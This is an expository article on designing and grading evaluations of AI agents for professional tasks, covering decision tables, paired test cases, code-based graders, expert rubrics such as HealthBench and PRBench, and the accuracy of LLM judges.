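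A genuine quotation can still mislead. It may come from a dissenting judge, or from a passage in which the court sets out an argument before rejecting it. An LLM judge or a lawyer therefore has to decide whether the source supports the proposition. The nearest available measurement of agreement on such decisions comes from web research. For *EverydayBench* (2026), two people classified 90 pairs of a claim and a web page as matched, partly matched or not matched. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.810, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them at 0.709 on average. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring categories as less serious than one between opposite ends. Court judgments are probably harder to read than most web pages, so agreement may well be lower for legal memos.

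### Writing a rule as a decision table

Many professional rules specify which outcome a case with certain features should receive. A branch check tests whether the agent reached that outcome. The developer writes the rule as a decision table and creates a test case for every row and boundary value. The agent must put its decision in a structured field, which the developer compares with the table.

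The US rule on metformin, a common diabetes drug, makes a good example. In patients with poor kidney function, metformin can increase the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in mL/minute/1.73 m². The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2016), ordered new wording for the drug's labelling, which manufacturers had adopted by April 2017. A developer building a live test should take the wording from the current label, but the 2016 text shows the method well:

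- Obtain the patient's eGFR before starting metformin, and at least once a year afterwards.
- Metformin is contraindicated if the eGFR is below 30.
- Starting metformin is not recommended if the eGFR is "between 30-45".
- If the eGFR of a patient already taking metformin falls below 45, assess the benefits and risks of continuing. If it falls below 30, discontinue the drug.

The right outcome depends on the eGFR and on whether the patient already takes the drug. Assuming that the laboratory reports whole numbers, the table looks like this:

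| Latest eGFR | Test values | Patient not yet taking metformin | Patient already taking metformin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none within the past year | No result | Obtain eGFR | Obtain eGFR |
| Below 30 | 29 | Do not start | Discontinue |
| 30 to 44 | 30 and 44 | Starting not recommended | Assess benefits and risks |
| Exactly 45 | 45 | For an expert to settle | No kidney restriction |
| Above 45 | 46 | No kidney restriction | No kidney restriction |

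Writing the table exposes an ambiguity at 45 that is easy to miss in the text. For patients already taking metformin, the rule applies "below 45", so a patient at exactly 45 is outside it. For new patients, the wording is "between 30-45", which may or may not include 45. A clinical expert has to choose a reading, and the developer should record the choice or leave the case out. The range more clearly includes 30, because the contraindication covers only values below 30 and a new patient at exactly 30 would otherwise fall under no rule.

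The six test values and two kinds of patient make 12 cases. The boundary values matter because agents and programmers easily confuse "below 30" with "30 or below". An agent that confuses them would fail two of the 12 cases, those with an eGFR of exactly 30. The same agent would pass every case if the developer tested only values well away from the boundaries, such as 20, 38 and 60.

The cases must also account for other rules that could change the answer. The FDA tells doctors to stop metformin at or before a scan with iodinated contrast dye if the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60. A patient with an eGFR of 50 has no kidney restriction in the table but would have to stop metformin for such a scan. The developer can state in each case that no scan is planned or add a column for scans. Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, although the developer can merge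 combinations where the condition doesn't change the answer.

The agent writes its usual clinical note and also fills in a field called "metformin decision" with one of the outcomes in the table. Every case should offer the full list of outcomes, so that the options don't give away the answer. A single line of code can then compare the field with the correct outcome. As with the conclusion of the Marlow Tools memo, an LLM judge should separately check that the note's prose agrees with the field.

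It helps to report results row by row, because an overall score of 10 out of 12 could mean that the agent misunderstood a boundary or that it failed to ask for missing tests, and these need different fixes. Passing every row shows that the agent applied the rule in those cases, but not that the tests ran every branch of the agent's own code, which is a separate measure.

### Paired cases

An agent can reach the right outcome for the wrong reason. Suppose a patient with an eGFR of 40 wants to start metformin, and the agent correctly advises against it. The agent may have applied the rule for starting the drug, or it may advise against metformin whenever eGFR is low. A second case, identical except that the patient has taken metformin for years, can distinguish these explanations, because the right outcome is then to assess the benefits and risks of continuing.

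The developer should give credit only if the agent gets both cases right. Otherwise, an agent that gives the same answer to both would score 50%. Pairs that differ in a fact that should not change the outcome, such as the patient's occupation, are also worth including.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Qwen*, generate cases from branches to train small models to use tools. They begin with a simple workflow, such as booking a flight, and have a larger model add branches. The agent books the flight if it is available and looks for a train if it has sold out. For each branch, the larger model works backwards to the records and customer request that would lead to it, a step that Lyu and colleagues call "branch-to-task inversion".

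Some of Lyu and colleagues' simulated customers try to push the agent into the wrong branch. In one example, an airline compensates gold members for a delay with cash and standard members with a voucher. A standard member claims to be owed cash, so the agent has to look up the membership level. The researchers keep a case only if a strong model can solve it and follows the intended branch.

In another of their cases, a user wants to nominate an athlete for an honour. The athlete has a grade average of 2.8, below the required 3.0, and is under a disciplinary hold, but the user claims that the academic office has confirmed the athlete's eligibility. The agent passes if it updates the athlete's public profile, which the rules allow, and does not submit the nomination. Without the profile requirement, an agent that did nothing would pass. But because the athlete is ineligible for two reasons,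 an agent that never looked at the grades could still refuse correctly. Two cases with one obstacle each, plus one with neither, would show whether the agent checks both. In Lyu and colleagues' training, a language model gave the verdicts, but code could decide this case from the tool calls and the profile record.

Generated cases can also lack the difference they were meant to have. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that writes software access rules and tests for them. Its language model sometimes produced a request that was meant to be rejected but met every condition for access, for example because it gave the file's owner and the user the same identity. The system now looks for such requests and uses code to change them so that one condition fails. Developers of professional tests can similarly run both cases through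 the decision table and confirm that the outcomes differ.

Reports should give separate results for refusals and permitted actions. Kang and colleagues tested a GPT 5.4 agent without added safeguards on 50 airline tasks. It succeeded in 86.5% of its attempts at tasks where it had to avoid a forbidden change, but in only 43.3% where it had to complete a permitted one. Meyer and colleagues found a similar gap. Their voice agents respected the restriction on account access in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes in only 54.8%. An agent that failed to verify the caller could still satisfy the access restriction by leaving the account alone.

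### Generating cases from a policy

Writing cases by hand is slow when a policy has hundreds of branches. *IntellAgent* (2025), an early system for automating this, represents a policy as a graph, combines rules from it at different levels of difficulty, and creates scenarios in which a simulated user talks to the agent.

Meyer and colleagues wrote their utility policy as a program that computes the correct result for any request. They started with 112 cases in which the caller wanted one thing and added further requests, keeping a combination only if the new request was still valid after the earlier ones. They selected 100 difficult combinations from the resulting 2,008. If such a program implements part of the policy incorrectly, it produces wrong answers for every case that depends on the error. Meyer and colleagues had a separate model review all 100 tasks and corrected the faults it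 found in the checks.

Their boundary cases also show how a gap can arise by accident. The policy allows a customer to postpone a due date by 1 to 15 days, once a year. Callers ask for an extension of zero days, of 16 days, or for a second one within 12 months, and the agent should refuse each time. But the simulated billing service could not extend the due date of a finalized invoice, so Meyer and colleagues excluded every task in which an extension should succeed. An agent that refused all extensions would therefore handle all these requests correctly. Adding a 15-day request that the agent should grant would close the gap, once the service can extend those due dates.

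*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) derives tests from the agent's past runs rather than from the policy. Its system, AgentEval, builds a graph of the steps in those runs and alters one step. In one test, the user asks for reservation details before saying which reservation, and the agent passes only if it asks which one. This works even without a complete written policy, but the graph may lack branches that the agent has never reached, so it complements a decision table but cannot replace one.

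### Turning an expert rubric into code

Decision tables suit rules with clear outcomes, but much professional work comes with a rubric written by experts in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues converted such rubrics into code for all their office tasks to keep scores comparable over the years. Scores from an LLM judge may change when a newer model replaces the judge. Their final set has 219 checks of whether files are usable and 2,009 of whether the agent completed the task.

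For each task, a language model drafted the rubric, and experts revised it. A coding agent translated the rubric into a program and then checked the two for mismatches. Experts inspected the program item by item. If an item was too subjective for code to check reliably, they rewrote it as something observable in the file, and the coding agent regenerated the program.

The experts then scored files from real agent runs by hand, and Zhou and colleagues compared each verdict with the program's. They distinguished four causes of disagreement, each with its own repair:

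| Cause of disagreement | Repair |
|---|---|
| The program contains an error | Correct the program |
| The rubric item is ambiguous | Rewrite the item |
| Experts interpret the item differently | Agree on a common standard |
| The task has several reasonable solutions | Extend the program to accept them |

This procedure is sensible for any team, partly because it allows for the human being wrong. Zhou and colleagues repeated it until the scores were "sufficiently aligned" with expert judgement, but they do not report how often the program and the experts agreed in the end.

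That figure would be valuable because some of the scores are surprising. At least two office workers completed each task, and an expert checked their files and sent back inadequate ones. Yet on 29% of the tasks, even the highest-scoring human submission got zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the difficulty of the tasks and the penalties for damaging a file. The experts' check was also less detailed than the rubric. Some of those zeros may still be false fails, but nobody can tell how many without an agreement figure.

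### When the program misreads the answer

If a deterministic check misreads an answer once, it will misread that answer on every run, and this consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. The problem matters a great deal when the program has to find the value in free prose, but seldom when the value is in a database field.

The crudest method is substring matching, which passes an answer if it contains a given text. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (April 2026), the first version of Gurram's study, reported that such a check agreed with human annotators at a kappa of only 0.049, about chance level. Caban notes that the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.835. Gurram's November 2026 revision points to a reason: scoring against a reference text is unreliable when the text describes the task rather than its answer, because finding part of it in an agent's reply then shows little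 about whether the reply is right.

Gurram replaced substring matching with a program that checks which tools the agent called, the arguments it used, the resulting state of the records, and whether the right tool results support the values in the answer. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under substring matching and 5.6% under the new program. Both methods give the same score every time, so repeating the substring check would not have revealed this difference.

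There is good evidence that the new program is the more accurate of the two. Its verdict differed from that of the majority of three human annotators in 18 cases, and replayed tool data supported the program in 16 of them and the annotators in none. It also detected an effect that language models largely missed. Gurram inserted one wrong argument into an agent's first tool call and compared 1,085 such runs with normal runs of the same tasks. The program measured a rise of 22.0 percentage points in the error rate, while a panel of LLM judges put the rise at 2.5. The correct tool results are on record for these tasks, which used simulated calendars, weather reports, medical data and shops, but a program checking a legal memo would have no such complete record.

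Even with a suitable reference answer, the result depends heavily on how the program extracts the agent's answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compared several graders on 153 data-analysis tasks. People judged that the agent's answer matched the reference in 72. A strict grader that used rules of thumb to locate the answer recognized 26% of those matches. With a parser that looked for the answer next to a keyword, the strict grader recognized 86%, and a lenient grader using a language model recognized 97%. A developer using the first version would have concluded that the agent was failing at data analysis, when the main problem was that the grader couldn't find its answers.

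Meyer and colleagues' comparison shows more exactly where code goes wrong. They had a program and two language models decide the same 744 checks, using the same evidence from 97 calls. The models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the program on 99.1% and 98.9% of the checks. Grouping the checks by the evidence they need gives this picture:

| Evidence the check reads | Checks | Terra disagreed with code | Luna disagreed with code |
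|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls or tool results only | 248 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls and the caller's turns | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Speech, in a few cases with tool results | 462 | 4 | 6 |

Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the language model was right in seven and the program in eight. All the program's errors came from parsing speech, such as misreading spoken postal codes or confusing the number of instalments with the length of a payment plan. The models' errors were less predictable. One model missed that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, and another gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence it had just quoted.

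The 99% measures agreement between two fallible methods, so it does not reveal errors they shared. It also depended on very explicit checks, which specified the value to look for, the part of the call to look in and the tolerance. With more general written assertions, a model had agreed with the program on the verdict for 76 of 88 calls. Explicit checks and matching evidence raised this to 85, but Meyer and colleagues changed both at once, so they cannot say which helped more. For developers, the results favour checking tool calls and records with code, and checking speech with a language model given precise instructions.

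The surest way to prevent misreading is to have the agent put the value in a structured field, as in the metformin example. If the deliverable has to be prose, a language model can extract the facts and code can apply the rule. *Think Before You Act* (2026) screens an agent's actions this way before they happen. It turns a customer-service policy into yes-or-no questions and, for each tool, a logical expression that combines the answers. A model answers the questions about a proposed action, and code evaluates the expression. The code treats an answer as "yes" unless the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. A developer who uses the method for testing should reconsider that threshold, since counting doubtful answers as "yes" can produce false passes.

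If a program must read prose, the developer should test it on many ways of writing the same value, such as "€1.2 million", "EUR 1,200,000" and "1.2m euros", and on variants of names and set phrases. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, found that its automated grader wrongly failed some outputs because its text matching was too strict, where experts accepted an equivalent wording. Running the program on a sample of real outputs in which a person has already marked the correct value will show how often it finds that value, and the failures will show which formats to add.

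## Rubrics written by experts

Zhou and colleagues could convert their rubrics into code because office files have many features that a program can check. Medical advice and legal opinions are mostly prose, so developers usually have experts write the criteria in ordinary language and an LLM judge apply them. Experts wrote such rubrics on a large scale for HealthBench, which covers medicine, and PRBench, which covers law and finance.

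### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply in each. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages.

Each HealthBench conversation has its own rubric, with a point value for every criterion. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation, according to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains that physicians prepare to write rubrics like these by reviewing example responses, describing ideal behaviour and identifying failure modes. Reading real responses helps them write penalties for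 mistakes that models actually make. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against those of physicians.

Scores rose quickly. OpenAI published these percentages for three of its models, the latest of them from August 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard subset | Criteria that at least two physicians validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
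| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The Hard subset has 1,000 conversations. On the validated criteria, even GPT-4o scored 88.7%, and the gap between it and GPT-5 shrank from 35 points to 7. Criteria that physicians readily agree on may be easier to meet. A developer who keeps only undisputed criteria could therefore end up with a test that barely separates good models from mediocre ones.

By late 2026 the full benchmark had much the same problem. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and compares medical benchmarks, ran HealthBench on eight models, from the flagship GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The standard deviation of the scores was 4 points or less, so the project dropped the benchmark. But the models differed clearly on the two medical reasoning tests that the project kept, where Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 55.4 and Grok 4.3 averaged 37.8.

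One of those two tests is HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the cases cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each case. The score is also adjusted for length because automated graders can unfairly favor long responses.

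OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on this test even when they had unlimited time and internet access. The company built both the test and the model, so results from outside are more informative. The *InclusionMed* researchers published theirs in November 2026. These are the length-adjusted scores, out of 100, for four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Median of the project's ten highest-ranked models | GPT-6 Astra |
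|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

The first and last rows each cover fewer than 35 cases, so small differences there mean little. The researchers also sorted the individual criteria by what they test. The models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that most severe errors in medical advice are omissions.

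### How PRBench's experts write and review criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies HealthBench's method to finance and law. 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks, based on their own work or on questions that clients ask them. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns.

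The person who wrote each task also wrote its rubric, which has 10 to 30 criteria. The rubrics contain 19,356 criteria in total, or about 18 per task. ProfBench has longer rubrics for far fewer tasks, with 2,448 criteria for 80 tasks.

Akyürek and colleagues set five rules for the criteria:

- Each criterion must be correct and precise.
- Together, the criteria must cover every aspect of a perfect response without repeating one another, so that a model does not lose points twice for one mistake.
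- Each must test one thing.
- Most readers should agree on whether a response meets it.
- It must contain all the information the grader needs.

The expert then weights each criterion, first choosing one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level's range. Essential criteria get 8 to 10, those that add depth or accuracy get 4 to 7, and optional extras get 1 to 3. Penalties use the same ranges with a minus sign, with −8 to −10 for errors that make the response invalid, harmful or unethical. Choosing the level first is meant to make the numbers more consistent.

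One finance task is to explain how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum in a market shock without being forced to sell assets. This ratio compares the assets a bank could quickly turn into cash with the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. A response earns 10 points for the correct formula and 7 for explaining how to swap weaker collateral for stronger. It earns another 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs, and that criterion includes examples for the grader.

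Another 10-point criterion in the same rubric requires all four steps in a list, so a response with three of them gets no points. That fits poorly with the rule that each criterion should test one thing.

A second expert reviews and edits each rubric, and an automated check looks for violations of the rules. Finally, an independent expert marks every criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it is well constructed, accurate and relevant. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Even at this high rate, a typical rubric of 16 or 17 criteria contains about one that another professional would dispute. The figure also doesn't account for missing criteria. A reviewer who agrees with every criterion may not notice that an important one is missing, so it would help to have the reviewer answer the task before seeing the rubric.

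In November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the Hard subsets. GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro had the top score in all four cases. The Hard subsets contain the half of the tasks on which the tested models did worst, so the low scores there are partly a result of the selection. Akyürek and colleagues kept the same top scores when they published the paper at a conference in July 2026, so the figures describe models that are now about a year old.

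Scores for separate groups of criteria are probably more useful to a developer than the total. Akyürek and colleagues grouped criteria by the skill they require and found large gaps that the overall scores hide. On advanced international and corporate tax law, for example, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 only 0.16. Web search helped some models and hurt others. On the hard legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Scores fell mainly because models relied on their sources and neglected to give a coherent answer.

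### The score and its penalties

PRBench takes its scoring formula from HealthBench. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion *i*, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 if it does not. For a criterion with a negative weight, 1 means that the response contains the error. The score for one task is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

A response's score is the points it earns minus its penalties, divided by the most points it could earn. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks, or zero if that average is negative. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 on HealthBench Hard may therefore reflect a negative average.

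Suppose a tax memo can earn 30 points and earns all of them, but it also tells the client to claim a relief that Parliament has abolished. The rubric has an 8-point penalty for this fatal error. The memo's score is

$$\frac{30-8}{30} = \frac{22}{30} \approx 73\%$$

If the firm accepts work that scores 70% or more, the memo passes, and the client files a false claim.

A larger penalty helps only up to a point. If a response earns all *P* positive points and incurs a penalty *p*, its score is 1 − *p*/*P*. It falls below a threshold *t* only if

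$$p > (1-t)P$$

If a rubric has 30 points and a pass threshold of 70%, the penalty for a fatal error must be more than 9 points to fail an otherwise perfect memo. With 100 points, it must be more than 30, which is three times the largest penalty that PRBench allows. A fatal error therefore counts for less in a longer rubric, unless the developer raises the penalties in proportion or makes the error a gate, which rejects the memo whatever its score.

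The wording of a criterion also affects the score. The expert could replace the penalty with a reward of 8 points for avoiding the abolished relief. The memo would then earn 30 of 38 points, or 79%, for exactly the same work. To remove this difference, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula when they compare categories of criteria. It measures how far a response lies between the worst and best possible scores:

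$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i + N}{P + N}$$

Here *N* is the sum of all possible penalties, written as a positive number. The memo scores (22 + 8)/(30 + 8), again 79%, whichever way the expert words the criterion. But a blank page now scores 8/38, or 21%, because it doesn't contain the error. The second formula is useful for comparing categories but a poor choice for deciding whether work is good enough to send.

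### Fixed criteria, compared checklists and checked claims

HealthBench and PRBench set the criteria for each task before any model answers it. Graders then apply the same criteria to every response, which makes comparisons fair. But experts have to write a new rubric for every task, and the rubric can miss errors that its author did not foresee. For example, a memo that cites a made-up court decision loses no points for it if no criterion covers made-up decisions.

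In *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), experts instead wrote one checklist for each type of document. The benchmark has 1,050 samples of 11 types of professional work, including summaries of court cases and clinical notes. The checklist for case summaries has 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wants. Experts took more than 10 hours to write it, but it applies to every case.

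Their grading method, CLEAR, also needs a human-written reference for each case. For each checklist item, one language model extracts the relevant content from both the output and the reference, and a second model compares the two extracts. An item counts towards precision if the reference contains everything the output gives for it, and towards recall if the output contains everything the reference gives.

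For example, suppose the reference lists two remedies, damages and an injunction, and the output mentions only damages. The remedies item counts towards precision but not recall. If the output matches the reference on two other items and contradicts it on a fourth, precision is 3/4, recall is 2/4, and their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.6.

The best of 11 models, all now old, was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an average F1 of only 26.8%. The models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the checklist items, but it was often wrong. A grader that checks only whether the required topics appear would have rated the models far too highly.

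The method's strictness may also partly explain the low F1 scores. A correct detail that the human author left out counts against the output, and so does a partly complete item. Ruan and colleagues checked the extraction step on two types of task and found it more than 90% faithful and complete. For the comparison step, they report only that two language models agreed, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89, so this check would miss errors that both models made. CLEAR suits documents that record facts, such as case summaries. It would be a poor choice for valuations, where one analyst's figures are an unreliable standard for judging another's.

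*JADE* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) grades reports on business purchasing, such as a search for certified suppliers of steel tumblers, without needing a reference. Experts wrote 17 reusable sets of principles in less than 15 person-days, whereas HealthBench's rubrics took its physicians 11 months. Experts or a trained classifier label each question by type, and a fixed mapping selects the principles for those labels. A language model then turns the principles into a checklist. After reading the report, the model writes a second checklist about the report's claims and reasoning.

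A verifier agent searches the web and gives each factual claim a score from 0 to 1. If a claim scores below a threshold, every conclusion that depends on it gets no credit. In one case, a report listed a price range of 999–1,199 Canadian dollars as roughly 730–875 US dollars. The verifier agent found that this conversion differed materially from the current exchange rate, so the report's argument about pricing got no credit.

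The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the evidence score, which is the average score of the claims. Suppose a report meets three criteria, worth 10, 10 and 5 points, and makes four claims, of which three are fully verified and one is false. A 10-point conclusion depends on the false claim, so the reasoning score falls from 25/25 to 15/25, or 60%. The evidence score is 75%, and the final score is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. Without the rule on dependent conclusions, the final score would be 75%.

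The published rule sets every dependent item to zero, including penalties, so a false claim can cancel the penalty for a serious flaw that depends on it. A developer who adopts the method should set only the items that award credit to zero and keep the penalties.

Lin and colleagues compared the system's scores with those of five experts on 180 reports. The correlation was 0.858, against 0.667 for an LLM judge that gave a single overall score. Without any claim checking, giving the judge a model-written checklist raised the correlation to 0.769, and basing the checklist on the experts' principles raised it to 0.844. Checking claims added little more and raised the cost per report from $0.057 to $0.126. It may still be worth the money, because a correlation over whole reports barely reflects a rare false claim, even one that would seriously harm a client.

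| | Fixed criteria | CLEAR | JADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts write | A rubric for each task | A checklist for each type of document and a reference for each case | Principles for a whole field |
| What the grader compares | The output with the criteria | The output with the reference, item by item | The output with generated criteria, and its claims with the web |
| What it tends to miss | Errors nobody foresaw | Good work that differs from the reference | Specialist facts that the output leaves out |

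A firm could combine the first and third designs by keeping a fixed rubric for what the work must contain and also checking the claims the work makes.

### Flaws in expert rubrics

Experts also write bad criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine flaws in criteria. The examples here are invented and use the audit memo for Marlow Tools, in which payment 17 left the bank before approval and nothing in the file explains why.

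| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The memo is suitably sceptical" |
| No evidence to check against | "The population is correct", with no ledger for the grader |
| Several demands in one item | "The memo gives the population, lists the exceptions and proposes a next step" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about the cause of payment 17 |
| Wrong target | "The memo describes the history of Marlow Tools" |
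| Rigidity | "The memo contains the words 'cause unresolved'" |
| Redundancy | Two items that both reward marking payment 17 as an exception |
| Easy to game | "The memo has a section headed 'Exceptions'" |
| Bad weighting | 8 points for layout and 2 for not calling the control effective |

Medical criteria can be vague too, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care". Earlier research on school assessment found that vague criteria lead human raters to rely on their general impression of the work instead of the criteria.

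Bad weighting is harder to spot because each criterion can look fine on its own. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert rubrics from two benchmarks, GDPval (professional deliverables) and Terminal-Bench. They had a panel rate each criterion as essential or not, and compared the ratings with the experts' weights. Of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, 10 gave more points to the less essential criteria. The average correlation between weight and importance was weak, at about 0.2.

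However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, so "backwards" means contrary to a language model's opinion, and the human experts may have been right in some of the 10 cases. A developer can repeat the test with people by asking just two or three professionals to mark the essential criteria without showing them the weights.

Aich and colleagues also calculated how little a response can lose by failing an essential criterion. For each rubric, they supposed that a response fails only the essential criterion with the lowest weight. The response would keep 95% of its score on average. About 84% of the points in these rubrics were on essential criteria, so the loss is small mainly because the points are spread over many items, and a better order of weights would not solve that.

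To test whether such flaws can be detected automatically, they inserted eight of the nine, all except bad weighting, into the 60 rubrics, one flaw at a time. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw in each altered rubric, or to answer "none" for the originals. It was right in 56.7% of cases. It missed the flaw in all 60 rubrics whose criteria had no evidence to check against, and it answered "none" for only 18% of the originals. Some of the originals may have had real flaws, so the 18% probably understates its accuracy on them.

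A simple statistical classifier identified 75% of the inserted flaws from measurements such as the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. But it needs the sound version of the same rubric for comparison, which a developer with a new rubric doesn't have. Some of these measurements can also mislead. When Aich and colleagues merged several criteria into one, average relevance rose even though the rubric got worse. Anyone who tunes a rubric to such a measure will therefore tend to merge criteria that should be separate.

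### When a model writes the rubric

Expert time is the main cost of all these designs, so many developers now have a language model draft the criteria. For example, in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for questions about patient records, the model receives a question, the relevant data and a reference answer, and writes three to six yes-or-no criteria. It must quote actual values, as in "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, it must include a criterion that checks for the absence of a dangerous recommendation.

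The model must also check the reference answer before relying on it. If a conclusion is debatable, the criterion should test the reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. This rule is sensible, but the model has to identify which points are debatable, and it may miss a controversy that a specialist knows about.

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence on what a rubric loses when a model writes it. They tested their system on 474 of HealthBench's harder cases. GPT-5 summarized general principles from the physicians' rubrics, then used them to write its own checklist for each case. Scores from these checklists correlated at only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' rubrics, and at 0.154 when GPT-5 worked without the principles. After Lin and colleagues removed outliers that involved very specific clinical details, such as exact doses, the correlation was 0.530 for the remaining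 371 cases.

Part of the improvement comes from removing hard cases, and the removed details are among the most valuable things a physician contributes. If a checklist item only says "gives an appropriate dose", a judge that doesn't know the right dose will pass a dangerous response.

The same method worked much better on research reports. Across 214 tasks in ten fields, the correlation with expert rubrics was 0.736. It was about as high for business and finance, but only 0.478 for sports, where many criteria require particular names. Models thus seem able to write criteria for the general quality of an analysis, but experts need to supply the facts a good answer must contain.

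*ExecRubrics* mentions two other methods that keep more of the experts' own wording. Health-SCORE selects suitable items from existing healthcare rubrics for each new question, and RubricRAG retrieves related examples for a model to work from. Reuse saves time, but a reused criterion may include a condition or dose that does not fit the new patient, so an expert should still read the result.

A language model is also a weak reviewer of such drafts, given how often Opus 4.8 misjudged the altered rubrics. It makes sense for experts to spend their limited time on the essential criteria, the penalties and the exact values, and to let the model draft the rest.

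## How accurately a language model judges a criterion

HealthBench, PRBench and most other rubric benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so their scores depend on how often that model is right. Some judges are about as accurate as trained annotators, while others pass work that experts reject. Accuracy depends partly on the model and partly on how much the criterion leaves to interpretation.

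### One judging call

In the most careful set-up, the judge decides one criterion per call. Peng and colleagues use two such prompts in their benchmark, RuVerBench. For research reports, the judge receives the user's question, the whole report and the criterion. It must answer "yes" if the report expresses what the criterion asks for, in any wording, and "no" if the report covers only part of it. It then gives a short justification, which should point to a specific detail. For coding agents, the judge receives the agent's tools and full trajectory, and returns its reasoning followed by "success" or "fail".

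Item 7 of the Marlow Tools list forbids the memo to call the control effective while payment 17 remains unexplained. A call for that item could look like this:

| Part of the call | Content |
|---|---|
| Background | Nothing in the file explains why payment 17 left the bank before approval |
| Work to judge | The whole memo |
| Question | Does the memo conclude that the control was effective? |
| Evidence | Copy the words that settle the question |
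| Answer | Yes, no or cannot tell |

The exact quotation goes beyond what Peng and colleagues ask for, but it lets code confirm that the words appear in the memo. If the judge finds that something is missing, it has nothing to quote, so it can list the sections it checked instead.

The judge answers whether the memo contains the forbidden conclusion, and code turns a "yes" into "unmet". Asking whether the memo meets a criterion containing "shall not" would be riskier. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a study of judge panels, gives an example from HealthBench, where a response fails one criterion if it asks the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a response containing only such requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also marked the criterion as met.

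Judges also sometimes return an answer that the software cannot read. Peng and colleagues assign such answers a random verdict, which is a fair way to compare models. But a developer testing an agent should instead repeat the call or send the item to a person.

### Accuracy on reports and coding trajectories

RuVerBench contains 2,458 items, each consisting of one agent's output, one criterion and a human verdict. Of these, 1,615 use research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (word fragments). The other 843 use coding-agent trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens and run up to 180 turns. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work.

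Peng and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them in April and May 2026. They calculated balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criterion in each domain, and averaged the four. These are the results for seven of the models, in percent:

| Judge | Reports | Weakest category | Coding | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | Numbers and facts, 93.8 | 86.5 | Planning, 83.7 |
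| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | Numbers, 90.4 | 84.3 | Planning, 81.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | Facts, 90.3 | 85.0 | Tool use, 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | Logic, 86.4 | 89.4 | Requested task, 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | Numbers, 85.0 | 83.0 | Tool use, 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | Logic, 83.9 | 71.6 | Rules, 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | Format, 49.7 | 61.7 | Rules, 55.2 |
| *Human annotators* | *94.5* | | *90.5* | |

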